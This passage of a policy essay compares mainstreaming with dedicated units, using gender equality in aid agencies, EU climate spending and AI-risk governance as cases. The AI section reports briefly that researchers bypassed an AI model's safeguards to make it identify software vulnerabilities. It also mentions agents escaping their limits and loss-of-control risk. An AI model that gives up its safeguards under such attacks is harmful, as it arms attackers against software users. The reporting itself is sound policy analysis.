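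AusAID strengthened the specialists and the general duty at the same time, so its record can't show which of the two caused the improvement. The agency also expected that, in the short term, it would still have to judge its contribution to gender equality by monitoring inputs and processes. AusAID is the most encouraging case in the review. It shows that an agency can make its staff follow a policy, but it doesn't show that the policy then changes women's lives.

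### UN Women and the UN's scorecard

In 2010 the UN merged its gender bodies into a new agency, UN Women. This was a partial return to ring-fencing. UN Women runs its own programmes and helps set international norms, but it also coordinates the gender equality work of other UN bodies, which kept their own duty to mainstream. The change moved the UN closer to the twin-track approach that its Economic and Social Council had described in 1997.

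Two years later the UN system adopted a common scorecard, the System-wide Action Plan on gender equality (UN-SWAP). Every year each participating body rates itself as missing, approaching, meeting or exceeding the requirement for each indicator on a shared list, and UN Women reviews the reports. Most of the indicators concern the organisation itself, such as whether it has a gender policy, tracks its spending on gender equality and trains its staff.

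UN-SWAP addressed several of the gaps evaluators had complained about. Managers of an agency with no system for tracking its spending now have to report that every year, on the same scale as every other agency. An action plan like Norad's would be harder to lose. The ratings also let outsiders compare UN bodies and see which have stopped improving, which was nearly impossible in the 2000s.

A good rating doesn't show that gender equality has improved anywhere. A UN agency could go from meeting five requirements to meeting twelve over six years while its projects kept reaching the same women in the same way. A 2018 revision added indicators on results, but these largely measure whether a body plans for results and reports them, rather than whether it achieves them.

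Self-rating is a further weakness, because staff who find a requirement pointless can learn to satisfy it on paper. The Dutch ministry once required its staff to put proposed projects through a screening test, which many came to see as "an administrative ritual". At the World Food Programme, staff scattered standard phrases from the gender policy through their performance reports, which made it impossible to tell what anyone could do. Checks by UN Women should limit this, but reviewers working from documents can confirm that a policy exists more easily than they can confirm that anyone follows it.

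Rising scores would also be weak evidence that the scorecard caused the improvement. All the main UN bodies joined at about the same time, so there is no similar group without a scorecard to compare them with.

### How much the record proves

The evaluations don't provide enough evidence to conclude that mainstreaming failed and that gender equality needed a ring-fence. Almost every aid agency adopted mainstreaming after 1995, so evaluators had no control group of agencies that had kept to separate units. The agencies did organise the work differently, some with a strong central gender unit and others with most of the work spread across the agency, but the Evaluation Cooperation Group found the data inadequate to show which arrangement worked better. Evaluators of UN-Habitat, the UN's agency for cities, thought that any of these arrangements needed high-level political commitment to be effective.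 If they are right, an agency with committed leaders could succeed with either arrangement.

Defenders of mainstreaming can also point out that agencies hardly tried it. Despite the conditions in the UN's founding text on mainstreaming, agencies cut the specialists, kept budgets small and held almost nobody accountable. On this view, the evaluations cover only a poor version of mainstreaming, and the policy as intended remains untested.

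That is a fair defence of mainstreaming as an idea, but a weaker defence of recommending it to a government. Many agencies had the same shortfalls, and when evaluators returned to several of them years later, they found little change. A policy that needs steady attention from senior managers often doesn't get it, and whoever proposes the policy has to plan for that.

The older separate units, however, had many of the same problems. Risby and Todd noted that the difficulties USAID's women's office had faced came back thirty years later under mainstreaming. They also found that creating gender units or adding specialists had not produced effective leadership, because agencies gave the new staff no power over operations. Managers sidelined many of them and in some cases closed the units.

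Sweden offers evidence against separate organisation, even in a government that cared about gender equality. In 2015, its National Audit Office examined the government's gender equality initiatives and concluded that their results did not last because the initiatives were organised separately. The likely reason is that when a special project ends, its staff and money leave with it, and the ordinary officials who remain have never taken on the work as part of their own jobs. The Asian Development Bank ran a similar risk when it hired national gender specialists in six countries. Governments and the bank's own staff valued the specialists, but their salaries came from temporary funds.

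The Swedish audit doesn't settle the matter either, because permanent funding for separate initiatives might have solved the problem as well as integration would have. The audit is stronger evidence against short-lived projects than against permanent units with their own budgets.

Gender equality may also be an unusually hard goal to mainstream. When World Bank evaluators surveyed staff, 87% of the 167 who responded named a lack of demand from client countries as the most important constraint on their gender work. Some of the people the bank dealt with in those countries disagreed, saying that demand depended on whom the bank's staff chose to consult. The goal also threatened many of the men who would have had to carry it out, which was Longwe's explanation for evaporation, so a goal that doesn't threaten anyone might last longer.

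The evaluations support the narrower claim that when an agency shares out a duty without a budget, senior specialists or consequences for ignoring it, the duty fades once the initial enthusiasm passes, often within five years or so. Cutting the number of specialists seems to speed this up, because fewer people remain to train and prod everyone else. This counts heavily against replacing a dedicated unit with a general duty. It is much weaker evidence of how well a dedicated unit does alone, which researchers on women's policy agencies have studied by looking at the agencies' allies in women's movements.

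### The proposal to merge UN Women

UN Women may not survive as a separate agency. Secretary-General António Guterres has proposed merging it with the UN Population Fund (UNFPA), which works on reproductive health, population and gender-based violence. The proposal is part of UN80, a programme to streamline the UN and cut its costs after the United States withdrew funding.

Cullinan (2026), in *Controversy Over Merger Of UN Women And UNFPA Continues*, reported on 4 September that the UN's own assessment team had called the merger "a technically sound proposal", but only under specific conditions, such as preserving both mandates. The team found that the two agencies' mandates were distinct and complementary, and that their work on the ground overlapped little. It estimated that the merger would eventually save $32–38 million a year, under 2% of the about $2.2 billion the agencies spent in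 2024, and wanted the savings reinvested in the merged agency.

Fòs Feminista's *Getting UN80 Reforms Right* (2026), a paper by an alliance that campaigns on reproductive rights, estimates that only 20–30% of the agencies' work overlaps and warns that a merger would weaken UN Women's coordination of more than 40 UN bodies. In August more than 1,400 feminist organisations and individuals wrote to Guterres asking him to withdraw the plan. They objected to "building one larger, more exposed target" in place of two protected mandates. A study commissioned by the agencies' executive boards found that the two could save significant sums by working more closely without merging, and warned of transition costs and disruption.

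The merger would leave a dedicated body in place, so gender equality would not become a purely shared duty again, but UN Women would lose some of its ring-fence. It would no longer have a head who answers for gender equality alone, or a budget that managers couldn't move to other work. UNFPA is also more than twice its size, and UNFPA's health services are easier to count than UN Women's efforts to change what other UN bodies do. By the multitask argument, the coordinating role is therefore most likely to suffer if managers have to choose, though nobody can test this prediction yet. Supporters can reply that a larger agency would be harder for the rest of the UN to ignore, which matters if isolation was what held back the old women's offices.

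UNFPA's leaders told its executive board that the status quo was "not an option", but they wanted safeguards for the agency's mandate and operations.

Guterres can't carry out the merger on his own. According to the UN80 Initiative's *Strategic merger assessment* (2026), the General Assembly has to decide, because it set up both agencies as subsidiary organs. He told member states in early September that he would consider the next steps in light of the results the two boards had obtained. At the end of that month, the Center on International Cooperation's *High-Level Week Is Over, Now the Real Work Begins* (2026) listed the future of UN80 as a whole among the decisions still facing the Assembly in a session that runs until September 2027. Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will probably have to decide how hard to push for the merger.

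## What happened when climate goals were mainstreamed

The aid agencies that mainstreamed gender equality rarely gave it a budget, and many couldn't say what they spent on it. The European Union, by contrast, set a minimum share of its whole budget for climate change and published its climate spending each year. If the gender policies faded because they lacked budgets and spending figures, climate policy should have done better.

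### How the EU counts climate spending

In 2011 the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed that at least 20% of the EU's whole 2014–2020 budget be related to climate, rather than putting a large sum into a separate climate fund. National leaders agreed in 2013, and the EU raised the share to 30% for 2021–2027. The EU has one small programme dedicated to the environment and climate, called LIFE, but its budget of €5.4 billion is less than 1% of the total.

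To measure spending against a target share, officials assign each type of spending a coefficient of 100% if they expect it to contribute significantly to climate goals, 40% if moderately, and 0% otherwise. They multiply each sum of money by its coefficient and add up the results. The method adapts a set of markers that the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, introduced in 1998 to identify aid projects with environmental aims. The OECD intended the markers to give a rough indication of how much aid had such aims, not exact sums.

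Suppose a budget of 1,000 contains 100 for renewable energy, 200 for railways and 700 for everything else.

| Spending | Amount | Counted with railways at 40% | Counted with railways at 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renewable energy | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Railways | 200 | 80 | 200 |
| Everything else | 700 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 180 (18%) | 300 (30%) |

With railways at 40%, the budget falls 20 short of its 20% target. Officials could close the gap by moving 20 from everything else into renewable energy, which would pay for wind farms that would not otherwise have been built. Or they could raise the weight for railways to 100%. That would bring the count to 30%, enough to meet the next period's target as well, without moving any money. An outsider who sees only the total can't tell which one the officials did.

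The weights also never go below zero. Within "everything else", spending on motorways counts the same as spending on schools, so a government gets no credit for cancelling the motorways. In France's national budget, by contrast, officials can mark spending as harmful. In 2020 they classed 6.6% of the budget as good for the environment and 1.7% as bad for it.

The Commission defends its method by saying that it is easy to apply and creates little paperwork. That is an advantage in a budget with many thousands of projects, because estimating the emissions from each one would be expensive and might be inaccurate for the small ones.

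### What the auditors found

In 2021 the Commission announced that it had met its first target, with €216 billion of climate spending, or 20.1% of the 2014–2020 budget. The EU's external auditor disagreed a year later. The European Court of Auditors' *Climate spending in the 2014-2020 EU budget* (2022) put the overstatement at €72 billion or more, which left about €144 billion, or 13% of the budget. The auditors kept the Commission's three weights and asked whether the evidence supported the weight that each large item had received. These were their biggest corrections:

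| Item | Commission's count (€ billion) | Auditors' reduction (€ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Farm subsidies tied to basic environmental rules | 17.5 | 17.5 |
| Payments to farms in difficult areas, such as mountains | 16.1 | 16.1 |
| Village services and local development | 11.6 | 11.6 |
| Payments for environmentally friendly farming practices | 15.7 | 9.4 |
| Railways in the EU's transport and energy fund | 15.3 | 9.2 |
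| Organic farming | 7.5 | 4.5 |
| Electricity networks in the same fund | 2.8 | 1.7 |

Farming and rural development account for more than 80% of the overstatement. The first row of the table best shows how it arose. Farmers who receive subsidies must follow basic rules on matters like soil erosion, and they can lose part of the money if they don't. The Commission used 20% as a proxy for the size of that penalty. It then counted 40% of that fifth, or 8% of the subsidies, as climate spending. The auditors replied that real penalties were far below 20%, that many farmers got only a warning, and that small farmers were exempt. They also argued that an 8% contribution is insignificant and should have been given a weight of zero.

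Village services did no better. Of the 17 projects the auditors sampled, ten were for local roads and two had a link to climate action. Farming accounted for half of all the climate spending the Commission reported, but greenhouse gas emissions from EU farms had not fallen since 2010.

The transport and energy fund, the Connecting Europe Facility, is a real case of the relabelling in the worked example. The Commission reweighted its 2014–2020 projects using the more generous weights that the EU had adopted for the next period, which raised the fund's climate contribution from €11 billion to €21 billion. Without that increase, the Commission's total would have been about 19% of the budget, just under the target. This doesn't show that anyone changed the weights to meet the target, and there is a decent case for giving railways a high weight, since trains are among the cleanest ways to travel.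 But the auditors noted that building a railway causes emissions that can take decades to offset, and that similar projects in the EU's regional funds had a weight of 40%.

The Commission also counted mostly money it had planned or committed, some of which was never spent. In the European Social Fund, where it did use actual spending, it included €1.5 billion that came from national governments.

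The auditors called their figures, including the 13%, indicative, and they had to make the same kind of judgement as the Commission. For the last four items in the table, they lowered the weight from 100% to 40%. Someone who thinks organic farming deserves 100% can reasonably disagree, but restoring the original weights for all four adds about €25 billion and raises the share only to just under 16%. The target is met only if village roads and farm subsidies also count as climate spending.

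The Court had been making similar complaints since at least 2016, and the Commission had accepted several of its earlier recommendations, including one to report the actual emission cuts from an investment scheme. The Commission rejected the 2016 request for a common system to monitor what governments did in practice, because of the administrative burden on them. It only partly accepted a 2019 request to correct the weights for rural development, arguing that the method had to stay stable within a budget period so that figures remained comparable. That is a good reason to leave the weights alone, but it is hard to reconcile with the decision to raise them retroactively for transport and energy.

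More generally, the Commission had a conflict of interest because it proposed the target, managed the money, chose many of the weights and announced the result. UN bodies that rate themselves on gender equality have a similar conflict. Involving climate specialists didn't solve the problem, because the Commission's climate department led the annual count together with the budget department. A separate institution that chooses its own audits and publishes the results revealed the overstatement.

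### Whether the target moved any money

Even a correct count would not show how much the target achieved, because some of the €144 billion would have gone to the same projects anyway. Nobody can observe how the EU would have spent the money without the target. The evidence about particular funds is mixed.

The clearest disappointment is "greening", a scheme under which 30% of direct payments to farmers depended on practices meant to help the climate and the environment. The Commission counted €28 billion of this money as climate spending, but studies cited by the auditors found that the scheme changed farming practices on only 2–5% of farmland, because most farmers already met the requirements. According to an evaluation published by the Commission, greening's effect on emissions was probably low.

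The regional funds offer better evidence for mainstreaming. The law governing the largest, the European Regional Development Fund, set a minimum share for the shift to a low-carbon economy, ranging from 12% to 20%. The law also fixed the climate weights in advance, and the Commission ran a public platform showing climate spending by fund, country and programme. One study found that the weights in these funds generally matched what the spending contributed, although the auditors objected to some biomass and gas projects. These rules probably directed some money to energy projects that would otherwise have gone elsewhere, but the size of the effect is unknown.

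Mainstreaming looks most credible where it was closest to ring-fencing, with a legal minimum for a particular fund and weights that officials couldn't revise afterwards. For 2021–2027 the EU set a climate minimum of 60% for the transport and energy fund, which previously had no climate target. It also set minimums for several other funds. The auditors thought these targets would push more policy areas to focus on climate, but warned that most of the old counting problems remained.

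EU emissions did fall, by 24% between 1990 and 2019, ahead of the 20% target for 2020, but the budget target should get little of the credit. The EU also requires power stations, factories and airlines to surrender a permit for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit, and the Commission has reported that most national energy savings came from legal obligations and energy taxes rather than public investment. These policies impose duties on other people and penalise those who don't meet them. EU climate policy could therefore be fairly successful overall even though its budget mainstreaming was weak.

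Research on adaptation, which means preparing for floods, heat and other effects of a warmer climate, points to a similar gap between plans and action. Hens Runhaar and colleagues reviewed published case studies from around the world in *Mainstreaming climate adaptation* (2018) and found that governments wrote adaptation into their policies more often than they carried out the measures. Two common obstacles were poor cooperation between the organisations involved and a lack of sustained commitment from senior politicians, a problem also seen in gender mainstreaming.

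### The plan to dissolve the LIFE programme

In July 2025 the Commission proposed a 2028–2034 budget that would take mainstreaming further, with fewer, larger funds and a single target that 35% of spending should support climate and environmental goals. The old 30% target covered climate alone, so the increase is smaller than it looks.

*The 2028-2034 EU long-term budget* (2025), published by the Heinrich Böll Foundation, which is close to the German Greens, calculates what the 35% target would mean for each fund. The target amounts to €695 billion of a €1,985 billion budget. The five largest funds have their own targets, which add up to €660 billion. The remaining €35 billion could come from smaller programmes or from a fund exceeding its target, but no fund is required to provide it, so no particular manager would have missed a target if it didn't appear.

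Under the same proposal, LIFE would end as a separate programme. According to the French think tank IDDRI, "LIFE activities" would move into a new European Competitiveness Fund, under its section on the clean transition and the decarbonisation of industry. The European Commission told a member of the European Parliament that national governments could also pay for such activities from their share of another large fund, which covers farming and the regions. Of the five parts of a ring-fence, LIFE would lose its own money and most of its own mandate, though other funds would be allowed to pay for the same work.

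The Commission has a serious case. LIFE's current budget is less than 1% of the €695 billion promised under the broad target, so a government that cares about the environment should arguably worry much more about the rest. A small programme with its own rules and application forms also takes up applicants' time, and it can give other departments an excuse to treat nature as someone else's responsibility. When a dozen member states objected in October 2025, the environment commissioner, Jessika Roswall, pointed to the 35% target (Agence Europe, *Dozen Member States call for support for LIFE programme*).

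The two sums pay for different things. Much of the 35% will go to farms, railways and factories that have other purposes and supporters. LIFE pays for work that has few other sponsors, such as restoring habitats, and the European Environmental Bureau's *EU governments push to slash nature funding while preserving polluter subsidies* pointed out that many national authorities rely on it to carry out EU nature law. The bureau is a campaigning network with an interest in the outcome, but the multitask argument supports its worry. Officials running a fund for industrial competitiveness will find it easier to show results from a steel plant than from a peat bog. Because climate and environment now share one target, officials could also meet it through energy projects without spending anything on nature.

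Members of the European Parliament raised the same fear in November 2025. In June 2026, Italy, Austria, Luxembourg and Spain asked for guarantees for LIFE and warned that environmental objectives could end up subordinate to other priorities (Cuomo 2026, *Italia, Austria, Lussemburgo, Spagna*).

One compromise would end LIFE's separate existence but protect its budget. EUbusiness' *Parliament's budget committee backs LIFE but fails on climate and nature* reports that the committee wants to earmark €3 billion for LIFE inside the Competitiveness Fund and €2.4 billion inside the EU Facility, a reserve that the Commission would manage. The total of €5.4 billion matches the programme's current budget, before allowing for inflation. The earmarks would guard against managers spending the money on something else. They would do less to protect the programme's expertise, since two sets of officials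 with other responsibilities would decide which projects to fund.

### Where the budget negotiations stand

National governments and the European Parliament must both agree to the budget. The governments negotiate over a draft called a negotiating box, revised by the country that holds their Council's rotating presidency. Cyprus wrote the first version with figures. The Council of the EU's *Multiannual Financial Framework (MFF) 2028-2034* (2026), dated 11 June, kept the target of at least 35% but left defence and security spending out of the calculation. In a budget of 1,000 with 100 for defence, the target would therefore require 315 of climate and environmental spending instead of 350. The requirement would fall further if governments classed more spending as security.

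Under the June text, the national plans, which will fund farming and regional development, are also expected to devote 43% of their €705 billion to climate and the environment, or about €303 billion. At least €261 billion of the total is income support for farmers. If the final rules gave that support a weight of 40%, it would supply about a third of the required sum without any government changing anything. If they gave it a weight of zero, as the auditors did for subsidies tied to basic rules, governments would have to find the whole amount in the rest of their plans. The choice of weight could easily matter more than whether the headline target is 35% or 40%, but politicians give it far less attention.

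The June text reserved no money for LIFE. In a statement carried by EUbusiness, *Council presidency’s budget proposal offers modest progress for climate and nature funding* (2026), the environmental group WWF welcomed the 35% figure as a step forward but asked for 50%, with 10% for biodiversity. It also wanted governments to follow the Parliament and ring-fence LIFE's budget.

Ireland took over the presidency in July and proposed in October to cut the total to about €1.6 trillion, 8% below the Commission's plan. The European Environmental Bureau calculated that the Irish text would take €24 billion from the EU Facility, which is supposed to take on some of LIFE's work, and about €3 billion from the clean transition. These cuts illustrate a risk of folding a small programme into a larger fund, which is that governments can cut the fund for reasons unrelated to nature and reduce the money for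 nature without anyone proposing to.

The Parliament's negotiators rejected the Irish text. One of them, Siegfried Mureșan, said it "cannot be the starting point for an agreement", according to The Brussels Times' *EU budget battle intensifies as Parliament rejects Irish Presidency draft* (2026). António Costa, who chairs the meetings of national leaders, then proposed his own compromise on 21 November. Its total was 10% below the Commission's, according to The New Union Post's *Costa's 2028-2034 MFF nego box further cuts Global Europe* (2026). A cut of that size would lower the value of a 35% target by about €70 billion, roughly thirteen times LIFE's present budget, even if the percentage stayed the same.

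The leaders met on 26 November without reaching a deal. Executive Digest's *Reunião termina sem acordo mas foi passo necessário para aval em dezembro* (2026) reported that Costa called the meeting a necessary step towards political approval in December. Two days later, Euronews' *What now for the EU budget after a chaotic, inconclusive summit?* (2026) described serious doubt about whether the leaders would agree by the end of the year. They want to agree by then because, according to a July note from the Council of the EU (2026), the EU needs 2027 to pass the detailed laws if money is to reach recipients without a break in January 2028. Those laws will also have to determine what happens to LIFE.

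## Why spreading responsibility can work better than a separate unit

Aid agencies and EU fund managers neglected the goals they had agreed to share. But no women's office could have redesigned the agencies' roads, and the small LIFE programme could not have changed what the rest of the EU budget paid for. A unit devoted to catastrophic AI risk would have the same limitation, and the argument for mainstreaming starts there:

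1. The powers that could reduce the risk, such as export controls, cyber-security rules, biosecurity rules, government purchasing and intelligence, belong to line departments.
2. A small dedicated unit can't use those powers or order the departments to use them.
3. Departments use their powers mainly against risks they regard as their own.
4. Governments should therefore make departments responsible for the risk instead of handing it to a separate unit.

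Supporters of spreading responsibility can accept that departments tend to neglect shared duties. They claim that a half-hearted department with real powers will still do more good than a diligent unit without any.

### Who holds the powers

In the United States the relevant powers are spread widely.

| Power | Who holds it | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Commerce Department | Require a licence before foreigners can get a technology |
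| Cyber-security rules | CISA, the cyber agency in the Department of Homeland Security | Order civilian agencies to fix weaknesses in their systems |
| Biosecurity rules | Mainly the health and agriculture departments | Control which laboratories may hold the most dangerous pathogens |
| Purchasing | Every department | Refuse to buy unsafe systems |
| Intelligence | National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Pentagon | Judge from secret information how useful a model is to hackers |

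The claim that line departments hold the powers is sound for the misuse of AI, where a terrorist needs a pathogen or a hacker needs a weakness in someone's network, but much weaker for loss of control. Congress wrote none of these powers to let officials stop a company from training a dangerous model or using one internally, so mainstreaming would not enable departments to do either.

President Donald Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), divided AI security work in roughly this way. It gave several departments tasks with deadlines of 30 or 60 days. For example, CISA had to issue directives on cyber defence, and the Treasury had to set up a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. The order also told the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to design a voluntary framework for the most capable models.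 Under this framework, developers could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and the NSA's director would decide which models qualified.

Trump did not mention the US centre, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, which began as the US AI Safety Institute. He required the agencies only to consult the Commerce Secretary through the standards institute that houses the centre. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*, officials had reportedly pushed for the security agencies to keep control of national security work on AI.

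The order had named owners and deadlines, which made it firmer than most of the gender policies that aid agencies adopted after 1995. Like them, it offered no new money, since Trump made everything subject to available funds and asked the budget office to look for existing grants. It also narrowed the risk, because the NSA's test concerns advanced cyber capabilities. Under the order's wording, a model that was poor at hacking but could help someone design a pathogen would not qualify. When a government hands a broad risk to departments, each tends to take on the part closest to its existing work.

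### The export controls of June 2026

Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department showed how much a line department can do. On 9 June Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners. Amazon researchers then bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company shut off both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. The department lifted the controls on 30 June.

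The US centre could not have done this, because it has no power over releases. Lutnick sent one letter, backed by the threat of criminal penalties, and the company complied the same night. Other companies noticed. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) cites a report that officials cleared a broad launch on 8 July. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told Congress that companies now knew about the "tools at our disposal" if they didn't follow the June order, according to S&P Global (2026). Companies could more easily have ignored a voluntary framework run by a body without such tools.

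The department's authority to do this is less clear. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that customers use these models remotely and never receive a copy. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, the department had treated remote access to software as outside export law, and Congress was considering a bill to extend the law to it. Lutnick's letter also used a rule about military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia to restrict foreigners everywhere. One of Anthropic's customers sued, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its authority.

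Even a lawful export control works only while a company can cut off access. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, observes that developers lose control once they publish a model's weights, the numbers that make it work. After that, anyone with a copy can run the model, and officials have to look for other places to intervene.

It also does not follow that the department made a good decision. Anthropic found that every other model it tested, including much weaker ones, could reproduce the only demonstration of an attack in the Amazon report. It also reported that the US centre's researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed they were extraordinarily strong, a conclusion in which Anthropic had an obvious interest. The Center for AI Safety was less reassured. Anthropic had judged the version with fewer safeguards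 too dangerous for general release, and anyone who could easily defeat the safeguards would have something close to that version.

### The gap between expertise and authority

*A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, an Asia Society briefing on talks between the United States and China, describes an "expertise-authority gap" in which the officials who know most about testing advanced models usually have little power over them, while the officials with power usually can't test them. The briefing divides the governance of these models into technical evaluation, national-security review, weighing the effects on industry, diplomacy and political approval, and no American agency combines all five functions.

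China, despite its very different political system, also has no agency with both the authority and the specialised staff to evaluate the most serious risks. Its internet regulator does have more formal power over releases than any American agency, because it requires security assessments from developers of large language models. This suggests that giving a line department more power wouldn't close the gap by itself.

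In June the gap was within a single department, Commerce, which includes both the export-control bureau and the US centre. When a member of Congress asked Kessler whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he replied that the centre handled assessments for the department. He also said that there had been no review by other agencies and that the law did not require one. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) quotes a person close to Anthropic who said that the government had tested and approved Fable 5 before its release. If so, one part of the government approved a model that another part blocked three days later. In a June letter, published by Rep. Liccardo's office as *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), members of Congress asked the department for its criteria and the results of any evaluations.

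Suppose a specialist unit recognises nine in ten dangerous models, and the departments act on half of its warnings. Together they stop 45% of the dangerous models. If the departments instead work alone, recognise three in ten and act on every one, they stop 30%. At these detection rates, the departments stop more dangerous models with the unit than without it only if they act on more than a third of its warnings.

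If the departments hire their own specialists and can then recognise and stop 60% of dangers, a separate unit does better only if they heed more than two thirds of its warnings. The case for mainstreaming is therefore strongest when departments have their own experts, which costs money and takes more than declaring that responsibility is shared. The calculation leaves out false alarms, which departments without testers are more likely to raise.

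The US Energy Department's nuclear security agency comes close to that best case. Since April 2024, it and the national laboratories have tested Anthropic's models in top-secret conditions to see whether they could help someone build a nuclear or radiological weapon. The Asia Society describes them as the only part of the US government to have regularly run classified evaluations of advanced models. The agency also worked with Anthropic on software that detects dangerous nuclear requests, and other developers are now learning the method. The agency was already responsible for preventing the spread of nuclear weapons and already employed people who could recognize a dangerous answer. In the terms of the multitask argument, its AI work and its main work help each other. Few departments are in that position for loss of control, because it was nobody's job before AI.

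### Whether a dedicated unit must lack power

Most AI safety institutes lack regulatory powers because governments chose not to grant them, and the EU chose differently for its AI Office. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, gave an older example in his October speech *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026). He recalled that Parliament's early laws protecting children in mills achieved little because the state couldn't enforce them, until it created a factory inspectorate with four inspectors in 1833. He concluded that governments need expert institutions as well as laws. The inspectors were a tiny dedicated unit, but Parliament let them enter mills and enforce the rules, which counts against the claim that specialists must depend on other departments' powers.

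Governments have reasons not to copy this for AI. *Options for an AI Governance Entity*, by the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank, lists drawbacks of a new standalone agency, which could be slow and expensive to set up, struggle to recruit, and pull regulation away from departments that know their sectors. It could also keep issues from being missed because no department is responsible for them. An office inside an existing department could use that department's powers, but might view every issue in terms of the department's mission. A unit in the White House would be neutral between departments, but it couldn't regulate directly, so it would need them to act.

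A unit without formal powers can still have influence if it reports to someone the departments obey. Britain has set up an AI Taskforce that reports directly to the Prime Minister and is chaired by Lord Vallance, a former government chief scientific adviser. What it achieves will depend on the Prime Minister's interest, which can fade as senior managers' interest in gender equality did.

Most institutes today can't use other departments' powers, and giving a unit powers of its own would only partly solve this. A unit could license advanced models, for instance, but no government would let it run the intelligence services or hospital purchasing as well. Some of the work will stay with the departments however strong the unit is.

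### Britain's shared principles and its cyber bill

Britain has tried two versions of mainstreaming for AI. In a March 2023 white paper (a statement of planned policy), *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, the government asked existing regulators to apply five principles in their own fields: safety, security and robustness; transparency and explainability; fairness; accountability and governance; and contestability and redress. It gave the regulators no new powers and did not yet impose a legal duty to have "due regard" to the principles, though it expected to do so later.

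In February 2024 the government set aside £10 million to build regulators' skills and asked leading regulators to publish their plans for AI, which they did that spring. But the Conservatives lost power in July without legislating for the duty. Labour promised binding requirements for the developers of the most powerful models, yet more than two years later ministers were still deciding which powers to add to a cyber-security bill.

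The white paper led regulators that had never set out a position on AI to adopt one. Its weakness for catastrophic risk was that it divided responsibility by sector. A medicines regulator can judge an AI tool that reads X-rays, but the same underlying model may also write software for a bank and answer a student's questions about viruses, and no sector regulator is responsible for what the model could do across all these uses. By 2024 the government had conceded that highly capable general-purpose models might eventually need binding rules of their own.

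The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill is a firmer version of this approach. It updates the law that requires hospitals, energy companies and water suppliers to protect their computer systems and report serious incidents to their regulators. Ministers may extend this regime to loss of control over AI. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a written statement to Parliament on 12 October, Narayan (2026) announced that they were also considering how organisations might identify and report near misses.

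Ben Spencer, an opposition spokesman, had suggested something similar in February. His amendment (TheyWorkForYou, *Clause 15*, 2026) covered incidents in which autonomous systems failed in ways new to their sector, even if someone had prevented the harm. Counting near misses could make preventive work easier to measure in years with little actual harm.

The government tabled its own amendment on 19 October. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the amendment is meant to help the government understand how AI cyber-security incidents happen and prevent repeats. Secondary legislation will set out the details after consultation with industry. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, read the clause as giving ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms.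 If Parliament passes it in that form and ministers use the UK institute's staff for the testing, Britain would have combined expertise with authority without moving either into a new agency.

The bill still divides the work among several regulators. Travers Smith's *The UK’s new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* explains that more than one could designate the same company as a critical supplier, so the bill requires them to coordinate. This could happen to an AI company that sold the same agent to hospitals and water companies. As users of AI systems, hospitals and utilities can report that an agent has escaped its limits, but they usually can't see why, and they have no say in how the developer trained it.

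In another British programme, departments readily took up AI work. In two pilots, experts from the Government Cyber Unit helped 18 departments use AI to search their own software, and found and addressed 1,352 vulnerabilities in 548 code repositories. This made the departments' systems safer and gave the government a result it could publicize. However, a central team of specialists did much of the work, and fixing software is a far more familiar task than preparing for AI that evades control.

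Having a power and being responsible for a risk don't guarantee steady action either. Kessler's bureau runs American export controls, but as of July 2026 it had added nobody to its export blacklist since October 2025, which S&P Global reported was the longest gap since 2008. In the Anthropic case, the bureau's department acted within days. The difference suggests that political attention matters at least as much as responsibility. The Center for American Progress and other critics suspect that the administration's long quarrel with Anthropic influenced the June decision.

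### The Covid-19 Inquiry and lead departments

Britain's pandemic preparations are the best evidence against relying on departments to own a catastrophic risk. Under the "lead government department" model, one ministry leads planning for each kind of emergency, and the Department of Health and Social Care was responsible for pandemics. It had the expertise, the budget and a powerful position in government, so by the argument for mainstreaming it should have done well.

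The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, chaired by the former judge Heather Hallett, concluded in its first report, *The resilience and preparedness of the United Kingdom* (July 2024), that the country had been ill prepared for a catastrophic emergency. The plans concentrated on influenza, and on coping with deaths more than on preventing the spread of disease. A large exercise in 2016 had exposed serious weaknesses, but officials had fully acted on only eight of its 22 lessons when Covid-19 arrived. Planning for a possible no-deal Brexit had taken staff away from this work, much as new priorities pushed gender equality aside in the aid agencies.

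The Inquiry also objected to the lead-department model itself. A pandemic closes schools, courts and borders, and a health ministry has neither the knowledge nor the authority to make other ministries prepare for that. The Inquiry recommended abolishing lead departments for "whole-system" emergencies, meaning those that affect every part of government. The Cabinet Office, which coordinates government, would take over, monitor how well each department had prepared, and report problems to a committee of senior ministers. The Inquiry also wanted a new independent statutory body to assess preparations and advise on them.

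These findings weaken the claim that departments will act on a risk once they own it, but they do less to weaken the claim that departments hold the necessary powers. The Inquiry wanted departments to keep preparing their own services, with someone above them able to check the work. It did not propose a separate pandemic agency to run schools and hospitals during an outbreak. A defender of mainstreaming can accept all of this, provided that someone inspects what departments do when responsibility is shared.

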